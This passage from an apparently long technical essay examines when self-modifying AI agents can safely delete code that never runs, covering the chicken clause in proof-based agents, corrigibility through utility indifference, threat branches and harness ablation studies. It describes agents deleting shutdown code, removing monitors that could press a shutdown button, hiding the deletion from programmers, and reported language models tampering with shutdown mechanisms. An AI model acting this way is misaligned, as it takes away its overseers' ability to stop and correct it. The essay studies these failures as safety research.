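Slepnev's argument also applies to every other spurious proof. If PA proved that taking 10 gives 0, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take 10, because it already proves that taking 10 gives 10. The clause would then run, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent can therefore find only the correct values, so it records 5 and 10 and takes 10.

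*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a finite clause that needs no oracle, for an agent that lists proofs in order of length. Suppose the correct proofs have length at most *L*. The agent only has to avoid predicting its own decision until it finds them. If it found a spurious proof by then, it could combine that proof with the correct one to prove that it won't take the action, and the combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2*L*. A clause that checks all proofs up to about that length therefore gives the same protection as the oracle version.

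This protection requires the designer to know *L*, and a commenter pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could make the correct proofs longer. The clause is also slow, because there are roughly as many strings of length 2*L* as there are pairs of strings of length *L*. A finite agent would spend most of its time on a check that never finds anything, and an agent trying to save money would propose to delete that kind of component.

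### What the deletion changes

Here is the 5-and-10 problem with and without the clause, using the bad search order from before:

| | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Times the clause chooses the action | 0 | 0 |
| What PA proves about the choice | Neither that the agent takes 5 nor that it takes 10 | The agent takes 5 |
| Value the agent records for taking 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff | 10 | 5 |

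A usage log would show that the check runs before every decision and that the `return` line never runs. A longer log would show the same thing, so collecting more data wouldn't help here, as it would with a part that an agent needs once a year.

Reachability analysis does no better. A stronger system, such as standard set theory, can prove that PA is sound and therefore that the `return` line is unreachable. That proof is correct, and it is the best evidence for deletion that dead code can have. PA itself can't prove the line unreachable, because that would again amount to proving its own consistency.

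Deleting an unreachable line is normally safe because the rest of the program doesn't depend on the text of that line. But this agent's main step searches for proofs in PA about the agent's own source code, so deleting the clause changes the search's input.

The definitions imply, although Benson-Tilsen does not discuss it, that an agent could safely delete the clause if its search kept querying the oracle about the old source code. The search would get the same answers as before, and the shorter program would take 10. But the program would have to carry a copy of its old code, including the clause, for the oracle to examine. An agent that reads its current source before each decision would lose the clause's protection immediately after deleting it.

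The comments on Slepnev's post include a proposal to remove the clause and change the final choice instead. The agent would ignore any action that PA proves it won't take, then choose the best of the rest. The reply was that this lets the formal system make the decision. If PA proved that the agent takes 5, no other action would be left, and the agent would take 5 regardless of the payoffs. The clause guarantees that the agent compares every action.

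### Playing chicken through the search order

Benson-Tilsen asks which search orders lead agents without an explicit clause to choose well. He assumes that the agent picks once from finitely many actions in a universe whose code it knows. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA proves the correct payoff for each action. The agent has an oracle for PA, PA is sound, and the order in which the agent tries utilities is simple enough for PA to reason about.

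Under these assumptions, he shows that the choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first utility the agent tries for it. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when its first guess for the better action is lower than both its first guess for the worse action and the worse action's true payoff.

A designer who knew the payoffs could choose an order that works. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent could try a payoff of 5 first for the first action (taking 5) and a payoff of 10 first for the second (taking 10). But if the payoffs were swapped, the same order would lead the agent to take the second action and get 5 instead of 10.

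Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best payoff whatever the true payoffs are. The agent must start with the highest possible utility for every action, or with a symbol for infinity that ranks above every real payoff. Suppose instead that some possible payoff is higher than the lowest first guess. If another action has that payoff, the agent will never take the action with the lowest guess, even if its true payoff is the best of all.

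He describes starting from infinity as analogous to the chicken clause. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that taking the action gives infinite utility. The agent would then choose an action that PA had proved gives infinite utility, but the actual utility would be finite, so PA would be unsound. His corollary is titled "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win".

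The theorem concerns search orders, so it does not imply that every good agent needs the explicit clause. An agent that starts its search from the highest utility is already protected and can safely delete the clause, while an agent that has the clause can search in any order. Each safeguard can substitute for the other, like the editing tool and the shell in the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent. Benson-Tilsen does not draw this conclusion about deletion, but it follows from his result and Slepnev's. An agent could therefore also delete the clause safely and then harm itself much later by rearranging its search to save time.

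Later versions of the theory have no separate clause. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how to rewrite the agent as a formula in provability logic, which has a symbol □ for "PA proves that". In Fallenstein's simplest example, the agent gets 10 for its first action and 5 for its second. It takes the first action if PA proves that doing so gives 10. Failing that, it takes the second. Let *A* mean that the agent takes the first action and *U* that it gets 10. Reading the two programs gives

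*A* ↔ □(*A* → *U*) and *U* ↔ *A*

Replacing *U* with *A* turns the first formula into *A* ↔ □(*A* → *A*). Since PA proves that *A* implies *A*, the right-hand side is true, and the agent takes the first action. Working this out doesn't require an oracle, and Fallenstein believes an ordinary program can find the answer for any agent and universe written this way.

The code of these agents doesn't need a separate chicken clause, as is sometimes said, but in the general version that Fallenstein describes, the rule for choosing an action provides the same protection. The agent collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then picks the pair with the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, that action would be paired with the best outcome of all, so the agent would still favor it. An agent looking for unused code would be less likely to find the protection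 in this rule than in a separate clause.

### Objections to the clause

Benson-Tilsen himself finds the clause unattractive because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. With the clause, the agent can't use PA to predict its own decision, even when the decision is obvious. Fallenstein's example suggests that this limitation is not always necessary, since PA proves in advance that the agent will take the first action and the agent still gets 10.

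*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that the clause looks for proofs about the action and can miss proofs about something that goes with it. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before taking it, and at no other time. A brain scan might then allow a proof that the agent will picture 5 without a prior proof that it will take 5. If it took 10, it would have to picture 10, which contradicts the scan, so any payoff for taking 10 becomes provable. The post also gives a version with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture.

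This objection doesn't seem to work against the oracle version. If PA proves that the agent won't picture 10, and that taking 10 requires picturing it, then PA also proves that the agent won't take 10. The oracle checks whether such a proof exists, so the clause covers this case. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited computing time, which might find the contradiction about the picture before it concludes that it won't take 10. The post also makes the fair, broader complaint that the clause prevents one kind of bad counterfactual without explaining what a good one is.

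In some universes the clause itself leads to a worse choice. Suppose the second action always yields 5. The first action yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, the clause guarantees that no such proof exists, so the first action would yield 10. A program that took the first action without any reasoning would get 10.

The agent with the clause takes the second action and gets 5. Within PA, the agent could take the first action in two ways: the clause could force it, or the main search could choose it. The clause forces it only if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and in that case the payoff is 0. If PA proves that the first action gives 0, the main search will prefer the second action, so the agent could take the first action only through the clause, and the first action does give 0. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that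 the first action gives 0, so the agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the second action.

This universe violates one of Benson-Tilsen's assumptions, because its payoffs depend on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. The example therefore does not contradict his theorem. But it shows that the clause can itself create a spurious-looking counterfactual, because the agent judges the first action by what would happen if the clause ran, and the clause never runs.

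The clause also extends poorly to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by assuming that it takes the action and calculating the expected utility. The probability of getting utility *u* after action *a* is

P(*u* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, P(*a*) is zero and the fraction is undefined. The obvious counterpart of the clause is for the agent to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal in a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements. An infinitesimal is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

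A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested imagining a small chance that a program acting at random has replaced the agent. Every action would then have a nonzero probability, so the fraction would have a value. Slepnev answered that when several copies of an agent interact, this would work as intended only if they shared the same random choices, which is unrealistic.

### Would the agent keep the clause?

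Benson-Tilsen asks whether the agent would delete the clause if it could, but does not answer. The arguments below are inferences from the definitions and theorems above, not published results.

An agent that follows the ordinary rule for dead code would delete the clause, because it uses time on every decision and a stronger formal system proves that it never chooses an action. But the same system also proves that, in the 5-and-10 problem with the bad search order, the version with the clause gets 10 and the version without it gets 5. An agent that compares these payoffs would keep the clause.

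An agent that has only PA can't establish what the clause is worth. The seven lines above prove in PA that the version without the clause gets 5. PA can't prove that the version with the clause gets 10, because such a proof would also show that this version doesn't take 5, and the clause would then make it take 5. The most PA can prove about this version is that it gets at least 5.

If the agent ranked the two versions by the payoff PA guarantees, they would tie at 5, and the agent would choose deletion if it saved any running time. It would then lose half its payoff, even though every step of the comparison was valid. Löb's theorem causes a related problem whenever an agent tries to prove that it can trust a successor that uses the same formal system.

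Giving the agent a stronger system, such as set theory, only partly solves this. If the agent uses set theory just to compare the two versions, it can see that the clause is worth keeping. If it also uses set theory for its ordinary decisions, it needs a new clause about what set theory proves, and set theory can't prove that this new clause never runs.

The closest later work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), studies when an agent has no wish to change its later self. Its agents maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs, which avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. In one result, an agent chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without it produces the same behavior.

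Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one response at a time, but only by also assuming that its choices don't work against each other. In their example of choices that do, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, so it may end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues describe the assumption that rules this out as bold and unjustifiable.

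Neither result settles what happens to the chicken clause. In their model, a self-modification forces a particular response to a particular observation, whereas deleting the clause affects the decision only by changing what the agent can prove about itself. Both results also allow an agent to be indifferent between keeping a part and deleting it, as the PA agent would be if running the clause used no resources. Benson-Tilsen's question appears to still be open.

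## Code for events the agent expects never to happen

The chicken clause matters because the agent searches for proofs about its own source code. Most idle branches are simpler and run only if a particular event happens. The event may be rare, like the interrupted write that would trigger the restore block. But an agent can also plan as if the event were impossible, and some events never happen because other people know how the agent would respond.

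### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An agent usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They also require the agent to preserve its creators' ability to do this when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

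One approach adjusts the agent's payoffs so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. If the AI values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion, it has no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong showed how to correct a utility function so that the two outcomes are equally good on average, even if nobody understands what else the function rewards.

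Soares and colleagues apply this to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, *U*ₙ, scores normal work, and another, *U*ₛ, scores how well the agent shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives

*U*ₛ + E(*U*ₙ if nobody presses) − E(*U*ₛ if somebody presses)

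where E is the average that the agent expects after its first action. The first correction pays the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels what it expects to get from *U*ₛ. Its expected total is therefore the same with or without a press. It still shuts down after a press, because by then its remaining choice affects only *U*ₛ.

### Why the indifferent agent deletes its shutdown code

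Suppose the agent's first action is to write its next version. Shutdown code slows the new version slightly, so its normal work is worth 99 with the code and 100 without it. Shutting down when the shutdown button is pressed scores 0, and failing to do so scores −1,000.

| | Keep the code | Delete the code |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Payoff if somebody presses it, before the correction | 0 | −1,000 |
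| Correction | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Payoff if somebody presses it, after the correction | 99 | 100 |

The agent deletes the code because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. It would do the same if a press were almost certain, or if failing to stop scored −1,000,000. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not accept any loss in its normal work, however small, to preserve its shutdown behavior. Before anyone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes *U*ₙ and believes nobody will. The same applies to anything it builds. In their example, an agent writing control software for construction machinery would spend no effort making the machines stop when someone presses the button.

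Without the correction, the agent would keep the code. If the chance of a press is 10%, keeping the code is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.1, and deleting it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, such an agent would write a shutdown function if it didn't already have one. But it would also try to stop people pressing the button, since a press lowers its utility from 99 to 0. The correction removes both this motive and the motive to keep the code.

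The corrected agent may also want to remove things that press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and a device presses the button on heads. The agent considers only the cases without a press, which are all tails, so it expects 0. Removing the device raises this to 5. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a monitor that shuts it down whenever its results look suspiciously good.

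### Later repairs

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of the failure comes from the model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman instead simulates an agent whose reward function is part of the world. The agent runs a car factory, and people press a button after step 6 to stop it making petrol cars. With a correction similar to the one above, the agent does protect the reward function that will apply after the button is pressed.

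The agent does not protect equipment it will need later. In one simulation, a process will disable the production of electric cars at step 10, and the agent can prevent this by building one fewer car at step 3. It builds the car anyway, so it produces nothing from step 10 onward.

To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent would be unable to achieve a minimum result after a press. With the penalty, the agent gives up the car and no longer builds a second petrol-car line that ignores stop signals. But it could still build such a line for petrol engines, because the reward function counts only complete cars.

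An agent may also trade away its safeguards. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. After Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. With a still higher penalty, the agent might devote many resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to modify that function.

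In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without losing reward, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. The agent has no reason to go out of its way to disable the update channel, since it can simply refuse, and the bonus leads it to accept. Hudson notes that this doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without reducing reward, so disrupting the channel has to lose the agent at least some reward. Deleting idle code usually benefits the agent instead. Hudson also describes an extension that passes corrigibility on to any agents that the first one creates.

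*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It ranks several utility functions and places preserving the shutdown switch above the task, so no saving on the task could justify deleting the code. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve shutdown "at all costs" might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

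*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on how agents treat requests to shut down and leaves the repair and preservation of safety measures out of its scope.

### Three motives for deletion

An agent might delete its shutdown code to save money if it doesn't care what the code does, or it might delete the code because it opposes being shut down. These motives call for different precautions.

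If an agent only wants to save money, it values the code but not enough to pay for it. In the example above, without the correction, keeping the code costs 1 if nobody presses the button, and deleting it costs 1,000 if somebody does. The agent deletes the code only if it thinks the chance of a press is below 1 in 1,001. Better evidence about that chance, or a cheaper version of the code, could change its decision.

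An indifferent agent will delete the code if doing so saves any resources. Better evidence won't change this, but a small loss from deletion will. In Holtman's factory example, the agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce that step's production by 1%. If production would stay the same, the agent may press the button, disable it or leave it alone. If production would rise by 1%, it presses or disables the button.

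An agent that opposes the code will delete it even if doing so uses some resources. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* describes an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Being shut down would mean fewer paperclips, so the agent wants its shutdown procedure never to run, and it might hide the deletion from its programmers. Evidence that someone is likely to press the shutdown button makes deletion more urgent for this agent.

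Current language models sometimes act as if they had this last motive. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how models respond to shutdown requests, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Researchers could learn more about the motive by varying how much of its score an agent must give up to remove the mechanism, since an agent that accepts a lower score to remove it is doing more than tidying up.

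### Judging the future by present or future goals

An agent that can rewrite its goals can also change what counts as a loss. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that can make any change to themselves at any time. The agents differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they foresee how a change will affect their later actions.

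| Agent | Utility function it uses | Foresees its changed behavior? | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Not necessarily | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent can give itself a utility function that assigns the top score to everything, after which losing a file is as good as saving it. The ignorant agent predicts its future as if its present code would still be running, so it expects to restore damaged files even if it deletes the restore block. Only the realistic agent foresees that its later self will lose files without the block and counts this as a loss.

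Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function, so its designers don't need to penalize self-modification. But this guarantee covers only what that function values. If the function rewards only the task, the agent will foresee that shutdown means lost work, which gives it a reason to delete the shutdown code. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

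The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. These include unlikely observations, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. But the theorem sets no limit on how badly the agent's code handles the aftermath of an action it never takes. If the agent is certain it will never overwrite the wrong file, for example, the theorem does not rule out deleting the code for recovering from that mistake.

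Real agents do make such mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step and discounts each later step by a factor γ, the most it can lose in future value through self-modification by step *t* is, up to a constant factor,

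min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at step 45, and 10 at step 67, which is everything the agent could have earned from then on. The loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to distant disasters. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a deletion that ruins it 66 steps later. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will decline this badly, and they find no such growth for agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals.

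### Branches that work as threats

Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes can't depend on how it modifies itself. This excludes partners who read the agent's code and respond to it. A threat is useful only if it affects such partners, so their theorem can't be used to decide whether an agent can safely delete a threat.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Payoffs in each later round count for less by a discount factor δ. The agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Its partner can expect

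cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

defecting: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the partner gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting, so it cooperates and the punishment branch never runs. If the agent deletes the branch and cooperates unconditionally, a partner who reads the new code will defect in every round and get 50, while the agent's total falls from 30 to 0.

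If the partner can't find out about the deletion, nothing changes until the partner tries defecting. The result also depends on the remaining code. An agent that works out each response from scratch might still defect after a betrayal, but it might also forgive, because both players do better if they return to cooperation. If the partner expects immediate forgiveness, the partner can defect once and then cooperate, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. That is more than the 30 it gets by cooperating throughout, so the branch is valuable partly because it makes the agent retaliate without reconsidering.

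With permanent punishment, a single misread move could leave both players with 1 per round forever. The agent can replace the branch with a milder one. If both players defect for two rounds after a betrayal and then resume cooperation, the partner gains 2 from the betrayal but loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42 from the punishment. With one round of punishment, it would lose only 1.8, too little to deter it.

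When players can read each other's code, threats can work even in a game with only one round. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

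The instruction to defect never runs when the two copies meet. If one player deletes it, that player's program will cooperate with anyone. But its text no longer matches the other copy's, so the other copy defects and the player gets 0. Deleting a comment would also break the match. Even a deletion that doesn't change a program's behavior can therefore lower its player's payoff if others respond to the program's text.

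### Asking who would act differently

Before deleting an idle branch, an agent can ask who or what would act differently on learning that the branch was gone.

| Branch | Who or what might act differently |
|---|---|
| Restore block | Programmers, who would add checks to routines that overwrite files |
| Shutdown code | Operators, who might withdraw the agent's permissions |
| Overflow check | Attackers, who could send inputs that cause an overflow |
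| Punishment branch | Partners, who could profit by defecting |
| Chicken clause | The agent's own search for proofs |

If the agent can name someone, it should then ask what they can observe, such as its source code, its logs or only its actions. When it compares its versions with and without the branch, it also has to include how they would respond. Replaying old tasks won't show this, because their recorded moves were responses to an agent that still had the branch.

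An AI with no objection to shutdown could still have a reason to remove the indifference correction. Armstrong mentions the possibility of another agent that swears to blow up any AI whose utility function includes it.

The branch may still be necessary even if nobody would act differently. A power failure is just as likely after the agent deletes its restore block, and if one happens, the agent will lose the file whether or not anyone knew about the deletion.

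## Switching off parts of an agent's harness and measuring the effect

If an agent can't tell from its code whether it needs a part, it can switch the part off, run some tasks and see what changes. Researchers call this ablation. They also do it to the layers of neural networks, but a harness is easier to experiment on because its parts have names and boundaries. Ablation readily finds parts that an agent uses on ordinary tasks, but it can miss parts that the agent seldom needs or whose work something else can take over.

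### The procedure

The agent first divides its harness into units that it can switch off separately. A tool and the prompt text that explains it belong in one unit, because switching off only the tool would leave the model with instructions to use a tool it no longer has.

The agent then has to decide what "off" means for each unit, and this choice can determine the result. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built a small harness with three switches and ran it on 107 medical tasks. Turning off summarization meant keeping the full conversation history. Turning off planning removed the planning tool, its instructions and the displayed plan. The third switch hid the task tools behind a search function. The models found tools through the search but then called them directly by name, which the harness rejected. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did this in 95 of 96 runs on clinical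 calculations, and its token use tripled. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an awkward search function as well as the loss of direct access to the tools.

The agent runs each task with the unit and without it. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model and the limits on time and cost. The agent then compares the two results for each task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't hide the effect of removing the unit.

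One run per task is rarely enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. Some variation remained even when they turned off the model's random choice of words. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a small p-value does not solve this, because a test on two single runs cannot show how much each agent varies from run to run.

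### Pruning four harnesses

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP* (Saliency-based Harness Pruning), used ablation to decide what to delete. They tried it on four harnesses in five settings, all with the same language model. They tested OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. PaperQA2 answers questions from scientific papers, LIFE-harness handles customer service for an airline and for a retailer, and JIT agentfold fills a shopping cart.

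The researchers divided each harness by hand into 18 to 48 modules. They switched off one module at a time and ran the rest of the harness once on each of 30 to 50 development tasks. They compared each result with the median for that task across all the versions with one module missing, rather than with the result of the whole harness. For a pass-or-fail task, the median is the majority result. OpenHands had 27 modules, and therefore 27 versions, so the reference counts a task as solved if at least 14 of them solved it.

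For each module, they subtracted the reference from the result on each task and applied a paired t-test. If the differences over *n* tasks have mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, then

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*)

A *t* far below zero is evidence that the removal did harm. Without the fetch tool, which retrieves web pages, OpenHands solved 54% of its 50 development tasks, compared with a reference of 60%. The published p-value implies that the removal lost three tasks and gained none, so *d* is −0.06, *s* is 0.24 and *t* is −1.77. If the removal were harmless, a *t* that low would occur about 4.2% of the time. SHARP protects any module for which this figure is 5% or less, so it protected the fetch tool.

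SHARP ranks the other modules with a similar test on token cost. It first deletes those with the least evidence that removing them raises the cost, usually in batches of three. Gao and colleagues then ran each smaller harness three times on 20 to 60 validation tasks that they had not used to choose the deletions.

| Setting | Modules | Score with all | Score with protected modules only | Score with none |
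|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, general questions | 27 | 29.4% | 35.0% (3 left) | 14.4% |
| PaperQA2, scientific papers | 18 | 61.4% | 0.0% (3 left) | 21.9% |
| LIFE-harness, airline | 44 | 83.3% | No modules protected | 78.3% |
| LIFE-harness, retail | 48 | 75.0% | 72.5% (13 left) | 75.8% |
| JIT agentfold, shopping | 23 | 76.1% | 72.2% (5 left) | 62.3% |

Much of these harnesses seems unnecessary for these tasks. JIT agentfold scored 76.0% with nine modules removed and used 42% fewer tokens. One of the nine was an instruction to minimize the total price. In one task, the agent already had the right products in its cart, but the instruction led it to make 26 more searches and look up product details 26 more times. Without the instruction, it chose the same products with 74% fewer tokens.

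PaperQA2 scored highest with all its modules, and its score fell to 43.0% after nine were removed. Some removals also made it use more tokens. Without its completion tool, PaperQA2 can write an answer but can't end the run. In a run that Gao and colleagues inspected, it kept searching for papers and writing new answers until its budget ran out. On the development tasks, this version used about a million tokens per task, compared with about 300,000 for a typical single removal. It also solved 80% of them, more than twice the reference, perhaps because the extra searching helped. An agent that looked only at the score would have deleted the tool.

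### How much the OpenHands result shows

The most striking result is that OpenHands improved from 29.44% to 35.00% after losing 24 of its 27 modules, then fell to 14.44% without the last three. Each score comes from 60 tasks with three runs each, so the number of successes out of 180 was 53, then 63, then 26. If all 180 runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the first two scores is

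√(0.294 × 0.706 / 180 + 0.350 × 0.650 / 180) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The rise of 5.6 points is therefore only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The fall of 20.6 points is 4.7 standard errors.

Treating the runs as independent is a simplification. Three runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than runs of three different tasks. But each version ran the same tasks, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Neither correction is likely to explain a fall of that size.

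The 35.00% was also the best score among nine reduced versions, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The whole sequence is better evidence, because the eight versions that kept at least three modules all scored between 29.44% and 35.00%, and none did worse than the whole harness. The smallest of them used 27% fewer tokens. It seems fair to conclude that removing most of OpenHands' modules doesn't greatly lower its score on questions like these, but not that removing them makes it better.

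The retail results show that a single run can be misleading. On one trial per task, LIFE-harness scored 67.5% with all its modules and 85.0% with none. Over three trials, the scores were 75.0% and 75.8%.

The last three OpenHands modules were web search, the fetch tool and delegation, which passes subtasks to other agents. SHARP had protected only these three, so in this case removing modules one at a time had correctly identified parts that mattered.

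### Parts that cover for each other

Removing one part at a time worked much worse on PaperQA2, which has two ways to extract evidence from the papers it finds. The model can call an evidence-gathering tool. If it has gathered nothing by the time it writes an answer, the answer step gathers evidence automatically. PaperQA2 solved 38% of the development tasks without the tool and 32% without the automatic step, compared with a reference of about 35%. Neither difference was significant, so SHARP protected neither part.

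The harness still worked after the automatic step was removed. A later version also lacked the evidence-gathering tool, and all 114 of its validation runs failed. The completion tool and some workflow guidance were removed in the same batch, which may have contributed, but PaperQA2 had still worked when only one of those two was missing. The version with no modules did better than this one because it simply asked the language model for an answer.

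This is the same problem as with the editing tool and the shell in the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent. More tasks or more runs won't solve it, because when only one part is removed, the agent can use the other instead. The median reference doesn't help either, because every version used to calculate it is missing only one module.

When an agent switches off one part of its harness, another part that it would not think to check may take over. Wang and colleagues turned off summarization in several existing harnesses, using the same model and the same memory tasks. OpenClaw's score fell from 0.62 to 0.44 because its runs ended in an error when the history grew too long. Hermes's score stayed at 0.83 because it trims old history when summarization is missing. An agent running on Hermes could conclude that summarization is useless, delete it, and later delete the trimming code for the same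 reason.

Testing every combination of the 27 modules would reveal all cases where one part makes up for the loss of another, but there are 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Testing only the pairs would take 351 versions of the agent. At 50 tasks each, that is 17,550 runs, compared with 1,350 for removing modules one at a time, and it would still miss any group of three parts where each can make up for the loss of the other two.

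*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components using only 8 of the 16 possible on/off combinations. These are enough to estimate each component's average effect separately from the effects of interactions between pairs. But this kind of design can't separate some pairs' interactions from each other, so it may show that two components interact without showing which two.

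An agent can avoid most of this work by testing each deletion against its current version. Once PaperQA2 had lost its automatic step, retesting the evidence-gathering tool would probably have shown that it had become essential. An engineer at Anthropic started working this way after cutting back a coding harness radically. The smaller harness performed worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so the engineer tried again, removing one component at a time.

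Some evidence suggests that strong interactions are uncommon. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For a small model answering questions that require several facts, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each component explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. If that were typical, removing one component at a time would usually be a good guide to what each contributes. However, most of the variation came from tool use, which raised the average score from 0.043 to 0.204. Harnesses also often contain backups, and none of these five components is an obvious backup for another.

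Results can also change with the model. In single runs of Liu's experiment, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.072 and raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by the same amount. The engineer at Anthropic found that a second agent testing the first agent's work caught important faults when both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the second agent was worth using only on harder tasks. An agent therefore can't rely on an old ablation after its model changes.

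### A default that favors deletion

SHARP may delete any module unless the test shows that removing it does harm. If the test finds no harm, the module could be useless or the test could be too weak, and SHARP treats both cases the same way.

OpenHands solved 50% of the development tasks without its terminal and 54% without its fetch tool, yet SHARP protected the fetch tool and later deleted the terminal. The p-values imply that without the terminal, OpenHands failed nine tasks it had previously solved and solved four it had previously failed. Without the fetch tool, it failed three more tasks and solved no new ones. Removing the terminal therefore had a larger but less consistent effect, with a p-value of 0.084. The validation score did not fall after the terminal was deleted, but the agent could not have known this from the test.

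If removing a module makes some tasks go from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, SHARP protects the module only if there are at least three such losses. Two aren't enough, because they give a p-value of about 0.08 whether the test has 30 tasks or 50. In the airline setting, which had 30 development tasks, removing any one of three modules caused two losses and no gains. SHARP protected none of the 44 modules. An agent could get permission to delete more modules by running fewer tasks, since it would then be less likely to observe three losses.

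The median reference can also make modules look more useful than they are. In the retail setting, 44 of the 48 versions scored below the reference of 85.4%. This doesn't show that 44 modules were useful, because most versions will fail a few tasks through bad luck, and a majority vote across 48 versions removes much of that luck. SHARP protected 13 retail modules, and when Gao and colleagues removed those as well, the score rose slightly.

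Validation on separate tasks limits the damage from both kinds of error, and it revealed PaperQA2's collapse. But it can't reveal a loss that doesn't occur on those tasks. A more careful rule would allow a deletion only if the evidence shows that any loss is below a stated limit. Under that rule, an agent that ran fewer tasks could delete less.

### Safeguards that the score ignores

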